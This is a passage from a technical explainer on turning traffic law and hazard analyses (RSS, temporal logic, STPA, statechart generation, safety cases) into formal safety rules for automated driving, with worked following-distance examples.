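The middle row required legal research. According to the court decisions and commentaries that Rizaldi and colleagues consulted, a driver behind who has to slow down has not been endangered, as long as they can do so safely and without a collision. The law sets no fixed distance, but the vehicle behind must be able to stop in time if the one in front makes an emergency stop. Whether it can depends on both speeds, the road surface and the driver's reaction time.

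That distance must keep the two vehicles from touching at any point while they brake, so comparing where they would come to rest is not enough. Ignoring reaction time, suppose a car at 20 m/s that can brake at 8 m/s² is behind a lorry at 10 m/s that can brake at only 2 m/s². Each needs 25 metres to stop, so with almost any gap the car's stopping point would be behind the lorry's. But the car is much faster at first, and it will hit the lorry while both are still moving unless it starts more than 8.3 metres behind.

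Rizaldi and colleagues distinguish five cases of this kind. They used Isabelle, a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof, to prove that their distance checker gives the right answer in all five. Isabelle then generated the checker's code from the definitions used in the proof.

They tried the code on a simulated manoeuvre from an existing driving controller. The car was travelling at 16.7 m/s (60 km/h), with another car roughly 20 metres behind it in the left lane at the same speed. If both cars travel at the same speed and brake equally hard, and the reaction time is one second, the safe distance is the 16.7 metres the follower covers before reacting. The car satisfied this rule.

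The car failed another rule, which requires a driver to return to the right lane "as soon as possible". Rizaldi and colleagues had written this as □(merging ↔ safe to return), where ↔ means that each side is true exactly when the other is. The car moved back, but not at the first instant when there was room. It passed when they weakened the formula to □(merging → safe to return). However, a car that stayed in the left lane forever would also pass, just as a car that never moves can satisfy □ ¬collision. They point to a better remedy, a logic with time limits. The rule could then give the car a few seconds to comply, which is closer to what people mean by "as soon as possible".

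### Motorways and junctions

Maierhofer and colleagues use a logic with time limits for their motorway rules. One of them deals with a problem for any following car, which is that another driver may cut in and make the gap too short. In simplified form, their rule is

□((vehicle ahead in the same lane and ¬cut in during the last 3 seconds) → safe distance)

The car therefore has three seconds from the start of the cut-in to restore the gap. Other terms get numerical definitions. Braking on a clear road is abrupt if it exceeds 2 m/s². A car is in congestion if at least three vehicles ahead in its lane are travelling at 10 km/h or less. When traffic in the left lane is slow, a car may pass it on the right at a "slightly higher speed", meaning less than 20 km/h faster.

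Maierhofer and colleagues checked the rules against recordings, each several seconds long, of more than 2,500 vehicles. Of these vehicles, 63% kept a safe distance and 78% kept to the speed limit, but only 37% obeyed all the rules tested.

More than a third of the vehicles broke the distance rule at some point, even though the rule was lenient. It assumed that the driver behind reacts in 0.3 seconds and brakes at 10 m/s², almost as hard as the vehicle in front. For two cars at 20 m/s (72 km/h), that gives a minimum gap of about 7 metres.

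This weakens the case for starting from law, which rests partly on other people expecting the rules to be followed. On a motorway, they evidently expect something looser, and drivers may repeatedly cut into the gap in front of a car that keeps its legal distance. Maierhofer and colleagues are more optimistic, arguing that autonomous vehicles can keep a legal distance and still fit in with the flow of traffic because they react faster than people.

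Junctions matter more for accidents. *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, by Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff, cites German figures for 2019 that attribute 17.6% of car accidents to mistakes over priority, 18.9% to turning, reversing and similar manoeuvres, and 16.1% to following too closely.

They reduce much of the law on priority to comparing numbers. Each approach to a junction gets a number based on its sign: 1 for a stop sign, 2 for a give-way sign, 3 for no sign, and usually 4 or 5 for a priority road, depending on which way the car is turning. The vehicle with the higher number goes first. But if cars arrive from every direction at once at an unmarked junction, the law in some countries doesn't determine who has priority.

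The formalisation leaves out much of what makes real junctions difficult: pedestrians, cyclists, signals from police officers and obstructed views. Such gaps are normal in this field. In *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning*, Manas, Keser and Knoll (2025) describe encoding an entire traffic code as arduous, and find that researchers often begin with a subset, such as motorway driving.

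### Putting numbers on reasonable care

Traffic law also contains a general duty of care. It covers situations that no specific rule mentions, and it is harder to formalise because it names no manoeuvre. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, at the driver-assistance company Mobileye, proposed an exact reading of it called responsibility-sensitive safety (RSS). The following-distance rule for the example car comes from RSS. Sogokon and colleagues list the five principles behind it, which in slightly different words are:

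1. Don't run into the car in front.
2. Don't cut in recklessly.
3. Treat right of way as something that others give you, and never take it by force.
4. Take care where you can't see well.
5. If you can avoid a crash without causing another, do so.

The first principle leads to the minimum following distance. Call the speeds of the rear and front cars v_r and v_f. The formula comes from imagining the worst behaviour that the rule allows for:

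- The front car brakes as hard as it can, at a rate B. It stops after v_f²/2B.
- During the response time ρ, the rear car has not begun to brake and may even be accelerating, at a rate of up to a. It covers v_r·ρ + ½aρ², and its speed rises to v_r + aρ.
- The rear car then brakes at a rate of at least b. It needs a further (v_r + aρ)²/2b to stop.

The gap must make up the difference between the two stopping distances:

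minimum gap = v_r·ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)²/2b − v_f²/2B

If the result is negative, the minimum is zero. Comparing where the two cars stop is enough here because RSS assumes that the front car may brake at least as hard as the rear one, which rules out cases like the car and the lorry.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s, the response time is 0.5 seconds, the rear car may accelerate at 2 m/s² and the front car can brake at 8 m/s². The rear car could reach 21 m/s before it starts to brake.

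| | Rear car brakes at 4 m/s² | Rear car brakes at 6 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| Distance covered before braking | 10.25 m | 10.25 m |
| Distance covered while braking | 55.1 m | 36.75 m |
| Stopping distance of the front car | 25 m | 25 m |
| **Minimum gap** | **40.4 m** | **22.0 m** |

At this speed, 40.4 metres is about two seconds of travel and 22.0 metres is 1.1 seconds. A designer can choose the smaller gap, but the car must then brake at 6 m/s² whenever the gap becomes too short, even on a wet road.

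The formula of Maierhofer and colleagues has no term for acceleration during the response time. With the same figures it gives 35 metres and 18.3 metres, and with their own figures it gives the 7 metres mentioned earlier. The required gap at the same speed can therefore be 7 metres or 40 metres, although both formulas express the same idea of a safe distance. Most of the difference comes from the assumed reaction and braking, so agreeing on the formula settles little unless engineers also agree on those assumptions.

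In 2022 IEEE, a professional body for engineers, published a standard on these assumptions, IEEE 2846. It lists what a safety model must make assumptions about, such as how hard the vehicle in front might brake, but it does not set the values or require anyone to use RSS. A developer could therefore follow the standard and arrive at either gap in the table.

RSS also has a weaker claim to public agreement than the traffic code. Maierhofer and colleagues point out that it has no legal basis, because Mobileye, which wrote it, did not derive it from any country's law. Other people have to be persuaded that it captures what a careful driver would do.

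Sogokon and colleagues report another objection, that RSS is designed to keep the car from causing accidents, when the aim should be to avoid accidents altogether. For example, if a driver cuts in three metres ahead and brakes, the car behind may respond exactly as the rule requires and still hit the other car, injuring passengers. Under RSS, the driver who cut in is to blame.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reply that no car can be guaranteed to avoid accidents. A car with traffic on all sides cannot escape if a neighbouring car swerves into it, and the only certain protection is to stay off the road. They add that there would be no collisions if every driver followed the rules, because a collision happens only when someone breaks a rule. The fifth principle also requires the car to avoid, if it can, a crash that would be someone else's fault.

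The reply shows that freedom from accidents is too much to demand as a guarantee, but not that freedom from blame is enough. A careful driver leaves extra room beside a car that is drifting in its lane, well before any rule requires it. It is also unlikely that every driver will follow the rules, given that more than a third of the recorded vehicles broke a lenient distance rule within seconds. The fifth principle is the best answer to the objection, but how much it protects anyone depends on what counts as being able to avoid a crash.

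### When rules conflict

When a broken-down vehicle blocks a car's lane, the car can make progress only by crossing the lane boundary. No plan satisfies both the rule to make progress and the rule to stay in lane, so a program that requires every formula to be satisfied will produce no plan.

Webster and colleagues resolved the conflict between turning left and turning right by writing an exception into a formula, which works for a few rules. Halder, Kiltz and colleagues (2026) say in *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* that listing every combination of conflicting rules in advance is cumbersome and often intractable, so planners usually resolve conflicts while driving.

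The most common method is to give each rule a weight, add up the weighted violations and choose the plan with the lowest total. But weights that work in one situation may fail in another, and a large enough gain in progress can outweigh a violation that nobody would accept.

The alternative is to rank the rules by importance, as engineers do in the "rulebooks" that Manas and colleagues describe. Avoiding a collision might rank above keeping to the centre of the lane, and a planner may break a lower rule to keep a higher one. Some rulebooks leave certain rules unranked against each other. Halder and colleagues note that this can produce several plans with no way to choose between them, so they put all the rules in a single order.

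Their planner ranks plans the way a dictionary orders words. It first compares how badly each plan violates the top rule, and moves to the next rule only if the plans tie. In the example of the broken-down vehicle, the worst plan ends in a collision. Another gets furthest along the road but never returns to its lane. The best plan avoids the collision, makes similar progress and returns to its lane.

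This needs a measure of how badly a plan breaks a rule. Signal temporal logic, a version of temporal logic for quantities that vary continuously, gives each plan a score for every rule, so crossing a line by ten centimetres scores better than crossing it by a metre. Halder and colleagues add a measure that also accounts for how long the violation lasts.

Comparing plans rule by rule is slow, so Halder and colleagues combine all of a plan's violations into one number. For example, a planner could grade violations of three rules from 0 to 9 and write the digits side by side, starting with the most important rule. A plan that doesn't violate the top rule but severely violates the other two might score 098. A plan with only the slightest violation of the top rule scores 100, so the planner prefers the first plan. Halder and colleagues do the same in binary, which lets an ordinary optimisation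 program search for the lowest score.

Under a strict ranking, a plan that is slightly better on the top rule wins however badly it does on the rest. The rounding used in grading has the side effect of making this less likely, because the next rule decides when both plans round to the same grade. The engineers must choose the rounding steps carefully, since a step that is too coarse would hide a difference that matters.

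Traffic codes set some priorities but mostly do not rank their rules. Engineers have to do this themselves, and their ranking lacks the public agreement that made the law attractive. To defend it, they need to say what harm would follow from breaking each rule, which a hazard analysis records.

### Checking a choice before making it

In the same scene, a car may satisfy a rule by making one choice and break it by making another. *MakSafe* (Labzhaniia, Deantoni and colleagues, 2026) presents a research tool of the same name for specifying and checking road safety rules. The tool represents the road as connected lanes and each vehicle as the stretch of lane it occupies. From a vehicle's speed and acceleration, it works out every stretch the vehicle could cover within a set time. Whenever the car has a choice, such as which lane to enter, the forecast splits into a separate branch for each option.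 A rule can refer to lanes, occupied stretches, actions and time limits, and the tool reports whether the rule holds in each branch.

Ordinary temporal logic has no operators for position, so the rules above had to build it into terms such as "in the same lane". Unlike MakSafe, *Hybrid Spatiotemporal Logic for Automotive Applications* (Tulcan, Bohrer and colleagues, 2026) adds operators for front, back, left and right to the logic itself. The logic divides the road into a grid of cells, which suits motorway planning better than precise brake control.

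Labzhaniia and colleagues demonstrate MakSafe on a rule that the car must be at least two seconds from a collision with any vehicle in front. In their example, a car travelling at 5 m/s is about to reach a fork. Each lane has a vehicle 5.5 metres ahead of the car, moving at 5 m/s in the left lane and 2 m/s in the right. If the car goes right, it closes the gap at 3 m/s and would hit the vehicle in about 1.8 seconds, so MakSafe reports a violation. If it goes left, the gap stays constant and the rule is satisfied. If the car slows to 2 m/s before the fork, it doesn't reach either lane within two seconds, so there is no violation.

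MakSafe accepts the left lane on the assumption that the vehicle ahead will keep its speed. RSS allows for that vehicle braking hard. With the figures from the first column of the table above, RSS requires a gap of 5.7 metres at this speed, so the gap in the left lane would be slightly too short. At 20 m/s the difference is much greater. A car one metre behind another at the same speed satisfies the two-second rule, because the two never meet if both keep their speed.

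MakSafe is fast enough to check many plans while driving. In a benchmark with 10 to 50 surrounding vehicles and forecasts of two or six seconds, a complete check took roughly 23 to 61 microseconds. But the benchmark used an artificial road network, and Labzhaniia and colleagues did not test the tool on recorded traffic or in a car. The tool assumes that every other vehicle keeps a constant acceleration, and it does not yet handle curved roads or uncertain predictions. Labzhaniia and colleagues still have to prove that the stretches of road it computes match their definitions, as Rizaldi and colleagues did for their distance checker.

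## Building a behavioural model from a hazard analysis

Engineers have to analyse the hazards of a safety-critical system whether or not they use formal methods. An STPA hazard analysis pairs each dangerous command with the context that makes it dangerous, so analysts who finish one have done much of the work of writing formal rules. A program that derives the rules from their tables can't skip an entry, and it can label each rule with the unsafe control action it prevents.

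People who write rules by hand make mistakes. *A Systematic and Semi-Automatic Safety-Based Test Case Generation Approach* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2016) gives the example of an automatic train door that must not close while the train is stopped at a platform, the door is open and a person is in the doorway. In the formula printed for this requirement, however, the door is already closed, so a controller that shut an open door on a passenger would satisfy it. This is probably a misprint, but a model checker would check the formula as printed.

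Abdulkhaleq, Wagner and Leveson (2015), in *A comprehensive safety engineering approach for software-intensive systems based on STPA*, add an organisational reason for joining hazard analysis and behavioural modelling. Safety engineers often carry out STPA separately, and software developers usually don't know the method. In their approach, designers and safety analysts work together to draw a statechart, a state machine whose states can contain other states and run in parallel. A model checker then determines whether the chart obeys the rules from the analysis. Petzold and von Hanxleden (2024), in *From STPA to Safe Behavior Models*, instead generate the statechart from the rules, so that it obeys them from the start.

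### Context tables

"The computer brakes hard with nothing ahead and a lorry close behind" is clear to a person, but a program can translate it only if someone has expressed the context in variables. Thomas, co-author of the *STPA Handbook*, devised context tables for this purpose. The analysts list the variables in the controller's belief state that bear on the hazards, give each variable a few possible values, and make a row for every combination. In each row they decide whether it is hazardous to give the command and whether it is hazardous to withhold it. For "brake hard" in the following car, a small table could look like this:

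| Gap ahead | Vehicle behind | Hazardous to brake hard? | Hazardous not to? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too short | None | No | Yes [H-1] |
| Too short | Close | No | Yes [H-1] |
| Safe | None | No | No |
| Safe | Close | Yes [H-2] | No |

The second row is difficult because a lorry close behind may run into the car. The entry is "no" only because H-2 covers sharp braking *without need*. If the analysts had defined H-2 as any sharp braking in traffic, they would have had to write "yes" in both columns, and the car would have had no safe option. They might then have changed the design, for instance by making the car leave a longer gap in front whenever a lorry follows closely, so that it seldom has to brake hard.

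Tables grow quickly as variables are added. Ten variables with two values each produce 1,024 rows for every command. For large systems, Abdulkhaleq and colleagues use an algorithm from software testing that selects a smaller set of rows. Such algorithms typically cover every combination of values for any two or three variables, so they can miss a hazard that requires four conditions at once. Even a full table has gaps if the analysts have overlooked a variable. For example, a table without a column for the road surface has no row for icy roads.

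Some researchers now have a language model fill in the entries. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool in which an ordinary program creates a slot for every combination of controller, command and type of unsafe control action. The language model must fill each slot with an unsafe control action or explain why none applies, so the tool doesn't rely on the model to cover every case unprompted. With models from five vendors, the tool produced between 45 and 183 unsafe control actions per system.

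This division of labour is sensible, but the list is complete only relative to the control structure, which the language model itself draws. If the model leaves out a controller, that controller gets no slots. Each slot also represents a type of mistake rather than a context, so if a command is dangerous in three situations, the model could fill the slot with one and omit the other two. A context table would make that omission harder.

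### From the table to temporal logic

The translation divides time into steps. At each step the controller reads its inputs and gives one command or none. Let *c* mean that the context holds and *a* that the controller gives the command. The rules also need the operator X ("next"), where X *a* means that the controller gives the command at the following step.

| Type of unsafe control action | Early rule (2016) | Corrected rule (2024) |
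|---|---|---|
| Given | □(c → ¬a) | The same |
| Not given | □(c → X a) | Each time c begins, a must occur at least once before c ends |
| Too late | □((c → a) ∧ ¬(c U a)) | □(¬c → X(c → a)) |
| Too early | □((a → c) ∧ ¬(a U c)) | □((¬c ∧ X c) → ¬a) |
| Held too long | None | □((c ∧ a) → X(¬c → ¬a)) |
| Stopped too soon | None | □((c ∧ a) → X(¬a → ¬c)) |

The early rules come from Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, and the corrections come from Petzold and von Hanxleden. The corrected rules for "not given" and "too late" also have a clause for a context that already holds at the first step. The table omits this clause.

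The meaning of *c* depends on the type. In the rule for "given", *c* is the situation in which the command is dangerous. For an acceleration command, this could be a gap that is too short. In the rule for "held too long", *c* is the situation in which the command is appropriate, such as a long gap, and the controller must stop giving the command once that situation ends. An analyst who confuses the two will write a well-formed rule that requires the wrong behaviour.

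The early rule for "too late" has a logical flaw. Suppose the gap becomes too short. The first half of the rule, c → a, requires the car to brake at that step. But "c until a" is true as soon as *a* is true, so braking makes the second half, ¬(c U a), false. The car breaks the rule whether it brakes or not. Three short runs show the effect:

| Run | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Early rule | Corrected rule |
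|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt braking | Gap safe, no braking | Gap short, braking | Gap safe, no braking | Violated | Satisfied |
| Late braking | Gap safe, no braking | Gap short, no braking | Gap short, braking | Violated | Violated |
| Nothing happens | Gap safe, no braking | Gap safe, no braking | Gap safe, no braking | Satisfied | Satisfied |

The early rule can therefore hold only if the context never arises. Under the standard definition of "until", it also fails if the car ever brakes with a safe gap, so it is equivalent to □(¬c ∧ ¬a), which means the gap is never short and the car never brakes. The early rule for "too early" reduces to the same formula, although it is meant to prevent the opposite mistake. A model checker that applied either rule would reject every useful controller. Engineers would notice this, but they might not notice a rule that accepted everything.

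The corrected rule for "too late" applies to the step at which the context begins. If the gap was safe a moment ago and is now too short, the car must already be braking. This is stricter than Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues' rule, which gives the car a response time. Engineers who want to allow half a second would have to add it to the formula.

"Not given" has two reasonable readings. The controller may have to give the command at every step of the context, or at least once while the context lasts. Petzold and von Hanxleden attribute the first reading to the early rule, which they quote without its "next" operator. With the operator, the rule requires the command one step *after* each step of the context. If the gap is too short during only one step, a car that brakes in that step and releases the brakes in the next would violate the rule.

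Petzold and von Hanxleden choose the second reading, because the first would make two other types redundant. A car that brakes as soon as the gap is short, and doesn't stop braking too soon, is braking at every step of the context anyway. In full, the main part of their rule is

□((¬c ∧ X c) → X((a R c) ∧ ◇a))

where R stands for "release", and a R c means that the context must last at least until the controller has given the command. The part ◇a rules out a context that lasts forever while the command never comes. On this reading a single touch of the brakes is enough. The analysts must therefore also fill in the "stopped too soon" entry, or the rules will permit a car that brakes for an instant and then drives into the vehicle ahead.

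The corrected rule for "too early" is also weak, because it forbids the command only at the last step before the context begins. At ten steps a second, a car could brake for two seconds with a safe gap, release the brakes for the last tenth of a second before the gap became short, and still satisfy the rule.

These are choices about what ordinary words mean, and others could choose differently. In a 2025 follow-up, *Safe Behavior Model Synthesis*, Petzold and von Hanxleden acknowledge that the six types have no official interpretation and that STPA practitioners have not yet evaluated their interpretation. Mechanical translation prevents mistakes in individual formulas, but an error in the rule for one type would affect every entry of that type.

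### Generating the statechart

Once the program has the rules, it builds the controller as follows:

1. It creates one state for each command, and an initial state in which the controller gives no command.
2. For each "not given" or "too late" entry, it adds transitions to the command's state from all the others, triggered by the context. The program can't determine when during the context the command should come, so it picks the first step.
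3. For each "given" entry, it adds a transition from the command's state back to the initial state, triggered by the context. It omits this if another transition already leaves the state in that context.
4. For each "held too long" entry, it splits the command's state in two if the existing transitions don't already ensure that the command ends in time. The controller is in one half when the context holds and in the other when it doesn't. It must leave the first half as soon as the context ends.
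5. For each "stopped too soon" entry, it makes the same split where necessary, but the controller may leave the first half *only* once the context has ended.
6. It deletes transitions that can never fire and states that the controller can no longer reach.

The splits are necessary because rules about duration depend on the recent past. Splitting "accelerate" into "accelerate with a long gap" and "accelerate otherwise" records whether the gap was long a moment ago, which a single "accelerate" state doesn't do.

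Petzold and von Hanxleden prove that no run of the resulting chart violates the rules behind it, except possibly those for "too early". They argue by contradiction, one type of rule at a time. For example, they assume that the gap becomes short and the car is not braking at that step. The program adds a transition to "brake" with this trigger from every other state, and it adjusts the triggers so that no other transition can fire instead. The car must therefore be braking, which contradicts the assumption.

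The "too early" rules are an exception because following one would require the controller to predict whether the context will begin at the next step. In the 2025 follow-up, Petzold and von Hanxleden call this "not problematic", on the grounds that the construction never produces an early command.

The paper's own cruise control shows that the general claim is false. Its "decelerate" state has one exit for distances above the safe distance and another for distances at or below the minimum, but none for a distance exactly equal to the safe distance. A controller stays in a state until an exit condition is met, so a car that is already braking continues to brake at that distance. If the distance shrinks again at the next step, the car was braking just before the context began, which the "too early" rule forbids. The harm in this case is negligible.

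The theorem also requires a hazard analysis without contradictions, so engineers have to remove any before they generate the chart. Some contradictions reflect real dilemmas. In *Safety Analysis of the Steam Boiler in SCCharts*, Hamann (2024) uses an automatic train door to explain STPA. One hazard is that the doors open while the train is moving, and another is that people can't get out in an emergency. If a fire breaks out on a moving train, opening the doors causes the first hazard and keeping them shut causes the second. A program can detect this conflict, but people have to resolve it, perhaps by letting passengers escape into the next carriage while the train stops.

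Less obvious contradictions arise when two contexts overlap. For example, "brake when the gap is short" and "don't brake hard when a lorry is close behind" can conflict when both conditions hold. The method also assumes that the controller gives only one command at a time. A car that has to brake and switch on its hazard lights in the same context would need a combined command or a second controller.

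### Adding what the system is for

A behavioural model built only from unsafe control actions can describe a car that never moves. Suppose the only entries for "accelerate" are that the car must not accelerate when the gap is short or for too long. Neither entry creates a transition *into* the "accelerate" state, so the modelled car can brake and stop but never set off.

Petzold and von Hanxleden therefore add desired control actions. As analysts work through the contexts, they also record where the system needs a command to do its job and where the command would defeat the purpose. The program translates these entries with its existing rules, treating a command desired in a context like one that would be hazardous to withhold there, and an undesired command like one that would be hazardous to give.

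Counting a failed journey as a loss, as in the hazard analysis of the following car, would have much the same effect. In Petzold and von Hanxleden's cruise-control example, the only loss is a collision, so they need another way to specify that the car should drive. Keeping desired actions separate lets engineers see which rules they may relax for the sake of safety. In 2025 Petzold and von Hanxleden left open whether specifying desired behaviour is a suitable job for a safety analyst.

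Desired actions do not guarantee progress. Petzold and von Hanxleden describe them as covering liveness, but in the file their tool generated, the rule for a desired command has the form □(c → a). This is strictly a safety property, because the controller can violate it in a single step. The rule requires the car to accelerate whenever the road allows, but does not require it to reach its destination.

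### A cruise control in four states

The 2024 example is a cruise control that can follow another vehicle down to a standstill. The controller has three commands: accelerate, decelerate and stop. Its belief state contains the current speed, which may be below, at or above the speed set by the driver, and the time gap to the vehicle ahead, which may be zero, short or long. That makes nine contexts for each command. Petzold and von Hanxleden enter eight unsafe control actions and two desired ones:

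| Command | Unsafe | Desired |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerate | Given when the gap is short or zero; held after the gap is no longer long | Given when the gap is long and the speed is below the set speed; not given when the speed is above it |
| Decelerate | Not given, given too late or stopped too soon when the gap is short | |
| Stop | Not given or given too late when the gap is zero | |

The program begins with four states, one for each command and one for no action. The entries for "decelerate" add transitions to that state from the other three when the gap is short, and the entries for "stop" do the same when the gap is zero. These transitions already take the controller out of "accelerate" whenever acceleration would be dangerous, so the two "given" entries require no further transitions. The desired entries add a transition into "accelerate" and another out of it when the car is going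 too fast.

The program then splits "accelerate" because of the "held too long" entry and "decelerate" because of the "stopped too soon" entry, which makes six states. But in this example the controller accelerates only when the gap is long, so it can never reach the half of "accelerate" that covers other contexts. One half of "decelerate" is also unreachable. The program deletes both unreachable halves, leaving four states.

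The transitions in the generated file determine the next state in every situation:

| Current state | Gap zero | Gap short | Gap long, below set speed | Gap long, at set speed | Gap long, above set speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No action | Stop | Decelerate | Accelerate | No action | No action |
| Accelerate | Stop | Decelerate | Accelerate | Accelerate | No action |
| Decelerate | Stop | Decelerate | Accelerate | Decelerate | Decelerate |
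| Stop | Stop | Decelerate | Accelerate | Stop | Stop |

This controller avoids the flaw in the first state machine for the following car, because a stationary car accelerates only if the gap is long.

The last two columns show a different problem. With a long gap and a speed above the set speed, the car keeps braking if it was braking, but does nothing if it was doing nothing. A car that picks up speed on a downhill road would therefore not brake. No analyst chose this behaviour; the hazard analysis has no entry that requires braking in these contexts, so the program leaves the controller in its previous state. The theorem still holds because it covers only the rules that exist. Engineers would benefit from printing such a table and checking the cells that no rule determines.

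The stopping rule uses a time gap of zero, which literally means that the two vehicles are touching. In the 2025 version, Petzold and von Hanxleden replace this with a minimum distance, below which the car must stop. The formal rules were consistent before and after the change, so seeing the need for it required thinking about what the variable meant.

Engineers still have to add several things by hand:

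- the calculation of the time gap or the safe distance
- the initial speed, which would otherwise be zero
- the way the speed changes at each step, either from a sensor or as the effect of the last command
- the code that reads the sensors and drives the motors

They also have to add a way to switch the cruise control on and off. Abdulkhaleq and colleagues had earlier drawn a statechart of the same system by hand. Petzold and von Hanxleden point out that it has the same four states, but inside a larger state for "on", next to one for "off". The generator can't produce this nesting. Petzold and von Hanxleden suggest that analysts could name a variable for the larger states, but how to generate the transitions between them is an open question.

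### Trials on small machines

For the 2025 follow-up, Petzold and von Hanxleden built two Lego robots with wheels and an ultrasonic sensor. They programmed one to drive ahead and change speed several times, and gave the other a generated controller. They added the sensor and motor code without changing the generated part. The second robot followed the first as intended.

The researchers also tried a railway example in which two trains meet on a single track, dock so that passengers can change trains, then undock and return the way they came. The generated chart had eleven states, and the robots behaved safely in the several scenarios they simulated. These trials show that the generated charts can run on real hardware, but they are little evidence of how well the method works on a large analysis. The researchers didn't compare the results with a controller that engineers had built in the usual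 way, so the claim that the method saves time is supported only by argument.

Hamann tested PASTA, the tool that contains the generator, on a larger problem, a steam boiler with four pumps and a valve. Researchers often use this system to compare methods. Its control program has to keep the water level within limits even when equipment fails, and it switches between five modes, which are initialisation, normal, degraded, rescue and emergency stop. Hamann found that the tool could handle an STPA of this size, but left evaluating the tool's temporal logic formulas to future work. The boiler would be a good test for the generator because modes are the kind of larger state that it can't yet produce.

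### Three other routes

The generated chart models only the controller. It has no equation for how the gap changes when the car brakes, so the theorem establishes which commands the controller gives but not whether they prevent a collision. To prove that they do, engineers also need a model of the car's surroundings.

Researchers at the University of Southampton combine STPA with Event-B, a formal language for developing models. An Event-B model consists of variables, events that change them, and invariants, which are statements that must remain true after every event. Engineers start with a simple model and add detail in steps, and at each step they must prove that the new model is consistent with the previous one. Software lists what remains to be proved and completes many of the proofs automatically.

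For the following car, the first model might contain only the positions of the two cars and the invariant that they never overlap. The second would add the brake command, with conditions taken from the hazard analysis. The third would add the radar, and the proof would then fail because the car brakes according to the measured gap, while the invariant is about the true gap. To repair the proof, the engineers would have to state an assumption about the radar, for example that it never overestimates the gap by more than a metre, and increase the minimum gap to match.

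A failed proof can thus reveal an assumption that nobody had written down, which the statechart generator can't do. But using Event-B takes labour and skill, because engineers have to find the right invariants and choose the order in which to add detail, and they can't get either from a table of unsafe control actions. Event-B also works in discrete steps, so they have to approximate continuous motion or use an extension of the language.

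Mario Gleirscher, a researcher in formal methods for safety, focuses on what a system should do after something has gone wrong. In his risk structures, each risk that the hazard analysis identifies becomes a small state machine whose three main phases are inactive, active and mitigated. For the following car, one risk could be a short gap and another the loss of the radar. Together, these two risks have nine combinations of phases, such as both inactive or both active.

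The engineers then list the actions that can move the car from one combination to another, and a program searches for a path back to safety. If the radar fails while the gap is short, the car might brake first, then continue at low speed using its camera, and return to normal driving only when the radar works again. A context table has a row for each of these situations, but its entries concern one command at a time, so they don't show whether a sequence of commands leads to safety. If the engineers can estimate how likely each action is to succeed and how undesirable its effects are, the program can also compare paths. The comparison depends on the accuracy of these estimates, however, and engineers may have little data for rare combinations of failures.

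In the Risk Management Core, a process developed by researchers at the Technical University of Braunschweig and their partners, engineers first describe formally how the vehicle should behave in a scenario, drawing on traffic law and other expectations. They then assess the risk of that behaviour and refine it where the risk is too high. For example, the law may allow a car to pass a row of parked vans at 50 km/h. If a child could step out from between the vans, the engineers might require a lower speed or more distance from the vans, then assess the risk again.

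This order suits road traffic, where much of the desired behaviour is already public, and it gives each departure from the ordinary rule a recorded reason. It also makes purpose less of an afterthought than in STPA with desired control actions. But the engineers can stop refining only when the remaining risk is acceptable, so they need a way to measure that risk and someone with the authority to set a limit on it.

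## Setting safety goals and demanding evidence instead of a full specification

Governments have begun to set limits on risk, mostly in words rather than numbers. For example, a vehicle must pose no unreasonable risk, or must be as safe as a careful and competent human driver. The developer decides how the vehicle should behave and must then produce evidence that it meets the goal.

People who favour this approach doubt that anyone can write down in full how to behave on an open road. Their best argument is that nobody has done it for human drivers. A learner studies a rule book, passes a short test and then has a general duty to drive with care. When something goes wrong, courts decide what that duty meant in that case. A complete specification for a machine would have to settle all those cases in advance, including ones nobody has thought of. In a joint 2022 report, the Law Commission of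 England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission mention an aircraft landing on a motorway. Engineers could write a rule for aircraft, but they would also need rules for escaped horses, fallen power lines and an endless list of other events. Each is rare, but a large fleet will often meet one or another of them.

The doubters also point out that rules are only a means to safety. A developer who proves that a car obeys five hundred rules still has to show that obeying them keeps people safe. If the developer can show directly that the car is safe, there is less reason to write down every rule.

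This is a persuasive argument against requiring a full specification, but an engineer can't work out what to build from a goal alone. A programmer still has to choose the gap the car leaves at 20 m/s. In practice, then, the dispute is over how much detail a regulator should set.

### Why regulators leave out most of the numbers

Regulators can specify behaviour in detail when a system performs one task on one kind of road. UN Regulation No. 157, which covers systems that keep a car in its lane on a motorway, includes a table of minimum following distances. In the copy on Lexploria, a legal research site, these range from 2 metres at 7.2 km/h to 26.7 metres at 60 km/h. With the other assumptions as before, the RSS formula gives 30.2 metres at 60 km/h if the rear car brakes at 4 m/s² and 17.2 metres if it brakes at 6 m/s², so the regulation's 26.7 metres is within the range that engineers might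 choose.

Even this narrow regulation has a catch-all requirement for conditions that its detailed paragraphs don't cover. In those conditions, the system must reduce risk at least as well as a competent and careful human driver could. A self-driving taxi in a city would encounter such conditions constantly.

According to the preamble of a 2022 EU regulation, automated driving is too complex for performance requirements and tests alone, so manufacturers must also document that the system is free of unreasonable risk. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, requires a safety case and lists topics that it must address, but does not set pass/fail criteria for driving performance.

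Standards bodies have other reasons to prefer goals. A rule written around one type of sensor may keep developers from using a better one, and developers can tune a car to pass any fixed test. If a car crashed because it followed a prescribed rule, the manufacturer could also blame whoever wrote the rule.

### How a safety case works

A safety case begins with a claim, such as "this car is acceptably safe when it follows other traffic on motorways". An argument breaks the claim into smaller ones, each supported by evidence, and explains why they are enough to establish it. Safety cases are older than driverless cars. Britain made them compulsory for offshore oil platforms after the Piper Alpha disaster killed 167 people in 1988.

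For the following car, part of the case might look like this:

| Smaller claim | Evidence | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| A car that obeys the distance rule does not hit the one in front | A machine-checked proof | The car in front brakes harder than the proof assumes |
| The car measures the gap accurately enough | Recorded drives, checked against a more precise sensor | The recordings include few motorcycles or low trailers |
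| The car can brake as hard as the rule requires | Track tests on dry and wet surfaces | Ice, or worn tyres |
| The analysts found the hazards that matter | An independent review, and a log of surprises during trials | The trials were short, or took place in one city |

The formal proof supports only the first row, and the second and third rows support assumptions behind the proof. Engineers who write exact rules can therefore work on the same car as engineers who write safety cases. Hawkins and colleagues' method, SACE, produces material for this kind of argument.

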